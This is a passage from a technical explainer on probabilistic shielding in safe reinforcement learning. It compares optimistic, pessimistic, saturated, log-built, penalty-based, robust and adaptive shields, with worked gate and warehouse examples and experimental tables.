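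When no risk is acceptable, mixing safe policies is harmless, because a policy is safe exactly when each of its histories is safe, and a mixture has no new histories. With a positive threshold, safety depends on the sum of the risks over all histories, but the shield has access to only one of them. The press without a camera and the two robots in the corridor had several maximal solutions for a similar reason, but here the shield has the exact state and lacks only the agent's plan for situations that did not occur.

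### Guessing what happens elsewhere

A shield can fill this gap by assuming something about the rest of the agent's policy. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on every other path, and the pessimistic shield assumes that it acts as dangerously as possible.

Let h be a history with states s₀, …, s_t, and let dₖ₊₁ be the agent's choice in sₖ, possibly a random one. Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the first k steps, given the choices made so far. The incurred risk is the extra risk that the agent has accepted compared with the safest policy:

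irisk = Σ Pr(hₖ) · [Q_min(sₖ, dₖ₊₁) − V_min(sₖ)], summed over k = 0, …, t.

The optimistic shield allows the latest choice if this sum is at most ν − V_min(s₀). The incurred safety uses V_max and Q_max, the corresponding probabilities for an agent that fails as often as it can:

isafety = Σ Pr(hₖ) · [V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ₊₁)].

The pessimistic shield allows the choice if this sum is at least V_max(s₀) − ν. Both shields replace a rejected choice with one of the safest actions. They need only a running total, so they are almost as fast as a classical shield.

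In the three-stage example with ν = 0.2, suppose the agent tosses a coin at the first stage to decide whether to take the risky action. If it plays safely afterwards, its risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145, which exceeds the minimum of 0.1 by 0.045. The optimistic shield has a budget of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it allows the coin toss.

For the pessimistic shield, the highest possible risk is 0.271, so the agent must first achieve a safety gain of 0.071. If it took the risky action at the second stage too, its total risk would be 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. The coin toss therefore gains only 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405, less than the required 0.071, so the shield replaces it with the harmless action. This raises the gain to 0.081, enough for the shield to allow the risky action at the second stage.

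At the second stage, the optimistic shield allows too much risk. Taking the risky action there would raise the incurred risk to 0.09 after a harmless first action and to 0.0855 after a risky one. Both values are within the budget, so the shield allows the action in either case. If the agent takes it in both cases, its total risk is 0.2305, which is above the threshold. The shield makes this mistake because its calculation on each path leaves out the risk that the agent would take on the other.

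Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield is strongly permissive and the pessimistic shield is strongly safe. The optimistic shield is also weakly safe, meaning that along any single path, the choices it executes agree with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield is also weakly permissive, since it intervenes only if some unsafe policy agrees with everything the agent has chosen so far.

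The weak guarantees can provide very little protection. In the warehouse, driving leads to the aisle with probability 0.1, so any particular history that includes a visit to the aisle has a probability of at most 0.1. A shortcut there adds at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the incurred risk, and each further shortcut adds at most a tenth as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds 0.0012. With a threshold of 0.05, the optimistic shield therefore never blocks the shortcut, and a cart that always takes it crashes with probability 1.

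The pessimistic shield makes the opposite error. A cart that returns from the aisle can still take the shortcut later, so its worst-case probability of crashing is 1 whatever it has done so far. Because nothing the cart does lowers this probability, the pessimistic shield blocks every shortcut, just as the classical one does. The same happens in any model where an agent can always return to a danger that eventually proves fatal.

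### Saturated shields

At the two gates, a safe shield can allow policy A or policy B, but not both. A safe shield is saturated if allowing any other policy would make it unsafe. A saturated shield corresponds to a maximal strategy, whereas the theorem rules out a greatest one.

The two-gate example has infinitely many saturated shields because the agent may also choose its actions at random. For any p between 0 and 1, a shield can let the cart drive on with probability up to p at the left gate and up to 1 − p at the right gate. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, and raising either limit would allow a risk above the threshold.

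Heck and colleagues prove that every finite MDP has a saturated shield for every threshold ν that some policy can meet. The main step is to show that if each safe shield in a sequence allows more than the one before, the shield that combines them all is also safe. If the combined shield allowed an unsafe policy, that policy's probability of failure would exceed ν within some finite number of steps. Only finitely many histories and choices occur in those steps, so one shield in the sequence would already allow all of them and would be unsafe. This argument fails for liveness objectives, because no finite part of a play can violate them.

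The proof uses the axiom of choice and does not provide an algorithm. For an MDP without loops, a program can list all the paths and find a saturated shield by linear programming.

Every saturated shield allows at least as much as the pessimistic shield, and the optimistic shield is the least permissive shield that includes all the saturated ones. Saturated shields can differ greatly in how much reward they let the agent earn. If driving on earns 10 at the left gate and 1 at the right, a saturated shield that permits it only at the right gate rules out most of the possible reward. The optimality theorem for perfect safety filters therefore has no counterpart that holds for every saturated shield.

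### Building a shield from the agent's behaviour

Heck and colleagues use the agent's own behaviour to decide which policies to allow. Their offline method starts with the classical shield and a log of histories, each with the choice that the agent proposed next. It goes through the log in order:

1. Add the next history and choice to the shield, together with the earlier choices needed to reach that point.
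2. Compute the highest probability of failure among all policies that the enlarged shield would allow, working backwards from the longest histories.
3. Keep the addition if this probability is at most ν, and otherwise discard it.

Every shield in this process is safe, and the final shield makes the same decisions as some saturated shield on the entries in the log. However, the result depends on the order of the log, because an early entry of little use can force the method to reject a valuable one later. For example, if "drive on at the left gate" comes first, the method keeps it and must later reject the same choice at the right gate.

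The online method needs no log. It uses a fixed safe shield in each episode and adds the agent's proposals afterwards, so the agent may have to propose a risky choice once before the shield can allow it in a later episode. The threshold applies to each episode separately, so with ν = 0.05 an agent could still fail about 50 times in 1,000 episodes.

Updating the shield during an episode would remove the delay but also the guarantee. Driving on at any one gate is acceptable when considered alone, so the shield would allow it immediately at whichever gate the cart reached. Policy C would then run unchanged and crash every time, even though each shield used along the way was safe.

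Shields that depend on the whole history need a lot of data, because permission to take the shortcut after one history does not carry over to another. A cart that reaches the aisle on its first drive, for example, has a different history from one that gets there on its second. Heck and colleagues also construct memoryless shields, which generalise faster and take less space. But a memoryless shield can never allow the warehouse shortcut, even with a small probability, because a cart that keeps taking the same chance will eventually crash.

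### How much the shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models. The first is a corridor, a 5 × 3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. Two are drone-delivery tasks, on grids of 13 × 8 and 21 × 15 cells, in which the drone can hit other drones in one zone. The fourth is a power manager that has to serve requests before a battery runs out. The models have between 15 and about 87,000 states.

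Each model had three agents. A greedy agent had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety, a timid one had learned to prefer safe choices, and a third chose at random. The thresholds were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the corridor and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 for the other models. The offline shields used a million steps of experience. The table gives the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed during the first 50 steps, with the resulting probability of failure in brackets.

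| Model and agent | ν | Failure without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2% (0) | 2% (0) | 20% (0.100) | 20% (0.100) |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.2 | 0.125 | 2% (0) | 74% (0.125) | 94% (0.125) | 97% (0.125) |
| Power manager, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 77% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 84% (0.047) | 85% (0.050) |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 21% (0) | 100% (0.240) | 54% (0.160) | 66% (0.200) |
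| Small drone task, timid | 0.2 | 0.014 | 55% (0) | 100% (0.014) | 81% (0.009) | 86% (0.011) |
| Small drone task, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 72% (0) | 84% (0.052) | 72% (0) | 72% (0) |
| Large drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16% (0) | 92% (0.139) | 73% (0.197) | 74% (0.200) |

Among the shields that met the threshold, the constructed shields were usually the most permissive. For the greedy power manager, the additive δ-shield allowed every action, and the agent failed almost ten times as often as the threshold permits. In the last three rows of the table, the additive δ-shield met the threshold and allowed more than the constructed shields did. Its definition doesn't guarantee that it will meet the threshold, so a designer would have to check the result for each agent.

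Two rows show the practical effect of the impossibility theorem. The greedy agent in the corridor and the timid drone already met the threshold of 0.2 without a shield, so a strongly permissive shield would not have blocked any of their choices. The offline shields still blocked 3 percent and 14 percent of their choices, respectively. Limited data may also explain some of this blocking, since the method reaches a saturated shield only in the limit.

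All four models have a policy with no risk, so the original δ-shield allowed nothing beyond what the classical shield allowed, and the pessimistic shield allowed almost the same choices. In the large drone task, the optimistic shield allowed 97 percent of the greedy agent's choices, but the agent then failed with probability 0.586, well above the threshold of 0.2.

Memory helped in most cases. With the greedy agent in the corridor at ν = 0.1, a memoryless constructed shield allowed only 2 percent of choices, no more than the classical shield. For the power manager, memoryless shields did at least as well as the offline ones. At ν = 0.2, for example, they allowed 92 percent of the greedy agent's choices, while the offline shields allowed 91 percent.

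With the greedy agent and ν = 0.2, the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 queries per second, including simulation time. The online shield handled 700 to 1,800, because it has to solve a linear program to check a choice and must also update itself. Long episodes slow it down further. On the small drone task, its speed fell from 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. The classical shield needed at most about 10 megabytes of extra memory, and the constructed shields needed up to 432. In most cases, an offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of experience.

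### Choosing a controller by penalties

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) uses a numerical score to choose between incomparable controllers. As in the average-penalty method for parity games, the designer assigns a penalty to each action that the controller might block. The method then seeks the controller with the lowest total penalty that still guarantees the probabilistic requirement.

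Suppose a random event sends the cart to one of three gates, with probabilities 0.3, 0.25 and 0.25, and otherwise ends the episode safely. Driving on at any gate causes a crash, and the threshold is 0.5. The penalty for blocking this action is 5 at the first gate and 4 at each of the others.

| Where the controller allows driving on | Highest probability of a crash | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
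| first gate only | 0.3 | 8 |
| second and third gates | 0.5 | 5 |
| first and second gates | 0.55, unsafe | 4 |

The best safe choice is to allow driving on at the second and third gates. A method that started with the most valuable permission would choose the first gate and could then allow no other. With many gates, this becomes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The probabilities are the weights and the penalties are the values. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, and so is finding a memoryless controller with the lowest penalty.

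Dräger and colleagues also consider controllers that choose the set of allowed actions at random. In the example, such a controller could always allow driving on at the first gate, allow it at the second with probability 0.8, and never allow it at the third. The maximum crash probability is still 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5, but the average penalty falls to 0.2 × 4 + 4 = 4.8.

Heck and colleagues point out that, for an agent that does not randomise, a memoryless shield that lists allowed actions is essentially the same as a permissive controller. The methods differ in how they choose the allowed actions. The penalty-based method requires someone to judge in advance which actions the agent will find useful. The log-based method avoids this step and the NP-hard optimisation, but its result can depend on the accidental order of the log. In the example of the three gates, a log that began with the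 first gate would lead to the worse of the two safe choices.

### Telling the shield about the other paths

The impossibility theorem assumes that the shield knows only the current history. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent also has to divide up its remaining risk in advance. It starts with a violation budget equal to the threshold. Whenever it proposes an action, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if

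- each next state's budget is at least as high as an upper bound on the lowest risk attainable from there, and
- the expected budget after the step is no higher than the current budget.

In the two-gate example, the agent begins with a budget of 0.5. To follow policy A, it assigns a budget of 1 to the left gate and 0 to the right, averaging 0.5. Policy B requires the reverse. Policy C would need a budget of 1 at both gates, so the shield rejects it before the random event. The theorem does not apply because the shield can now distinguish A from C when the cart reaches the left gate.

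The agent can set the budget for each next state to the probability that its own policy would fail from there. If the upper bounds are exact, the shield then permits any safe policy. But the agent has to learn good budgets as well as good actions. The software chooses the budgets with a heuristic, so the learned policy may be worse than the best one the shield permits.

The word "robust" refers to uncertain probabilities. For each action, the model contains a set of possible probability distributions over next states, and the expected budget must stay within the limit even if an adversary chooses the worst one. Suppose the probability of reaching the left gate lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Assigning a budget of 1 to the left gate could then make the expected budget 0.6, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. If the agent assigns nothing to the right gate, it can assign at most 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83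 to the left, so the cart may drive on there with a probability of at most 0.83.

Suppose the upper bounds are not exact. Let e be their largest error, and let m be the difference between the threshold and the bound at the start. If rewards lie between −Z and Z and the discount factor is γ, the shield lowers the discounted return by at most 2Zε/(1 − γ), where ε = e/(e + m). With e = 0.001, m = 0.05, Z = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is about 0.39, while returns can range from −10 to 10. The limit holds only if the simplified model used for safety does not merge histories that differ in the real system.

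The probability sets can come from data. If 1,000 trials of the warehouse shortcut produced no crash, a 95 percent confidence interval for the crash probability would run from 0 to 0.37 percent. The method has to divide the permitted error among all transitions, which makes each interval wider. No number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer must either know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for each.

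The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pac-Man game, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. Shields based on confidence intervals met the required safety level. With few samples, agents using them earned less reward, and in one Pac-Man version the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to exist. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often failed to meet the required safety level when data were limited, although agents using them earned high rewards. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes. A policy that fails in 5 percent of episodes would pass all 15 with probability 0.46, so the proof is better evidence of safety here than the measurements.

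### Learning the probabilities during training

The robust method collects its samples in a simulator that can start from any state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with agents that must gather data while they act. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. By default, the method re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

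The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability of staying safe is within κ of the highest. The experiments used h = 100, θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01 unless stated otherwise. Like a δ-shield, it does not account for the risk the agent has already taken, so θ does not limit the total risk.

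When a shield estimates risk as an interval, its decision can depend on which end of the interval it uses. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. A robust shield can block an action just because the agent has rarely tried it, and then prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show the risk is within the limit. To avoid this, the agent ignores the shield in 5 percent of its steps and picks any action at random, so the training phase has no safety guarantee.

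The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times in five simulated environments. In most of them, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. The exception was a task in which one aircraft has to avoid another, where the final policies were unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, despite the limit of 5 percent. The agent had settled early on an imperfect route. Because it had the most data on this route, the route looked safer than the alternatives, and the robust shield kept the agent on it. In this task, the shield mostly had to fall back on the least risky actions.

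Updating the shield more often did not help. When the method recomputed the shield every 250 episodes, 12.9 percent of the aircraft episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0 percent when it did so every 2,000 episodes. In a task where an agent must walk around a predator, the average reward was −10.74 with updates every 250 episodes and 5.27 with the default setting. Each new shield changes the environment the agent experiences, and the agent's rewards often fell for a while after an update.

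How many steps the shield looks ahead can determine whether the final policy is safe. In one environment, the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but can lead to an accident. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the final policies took the dangerous road, earned a reward of 9.57 and were unsafe in 40.1 percent of episodes. When it looked ahead 100 steps, they took the safe road and earned 5.12 without any accidents.
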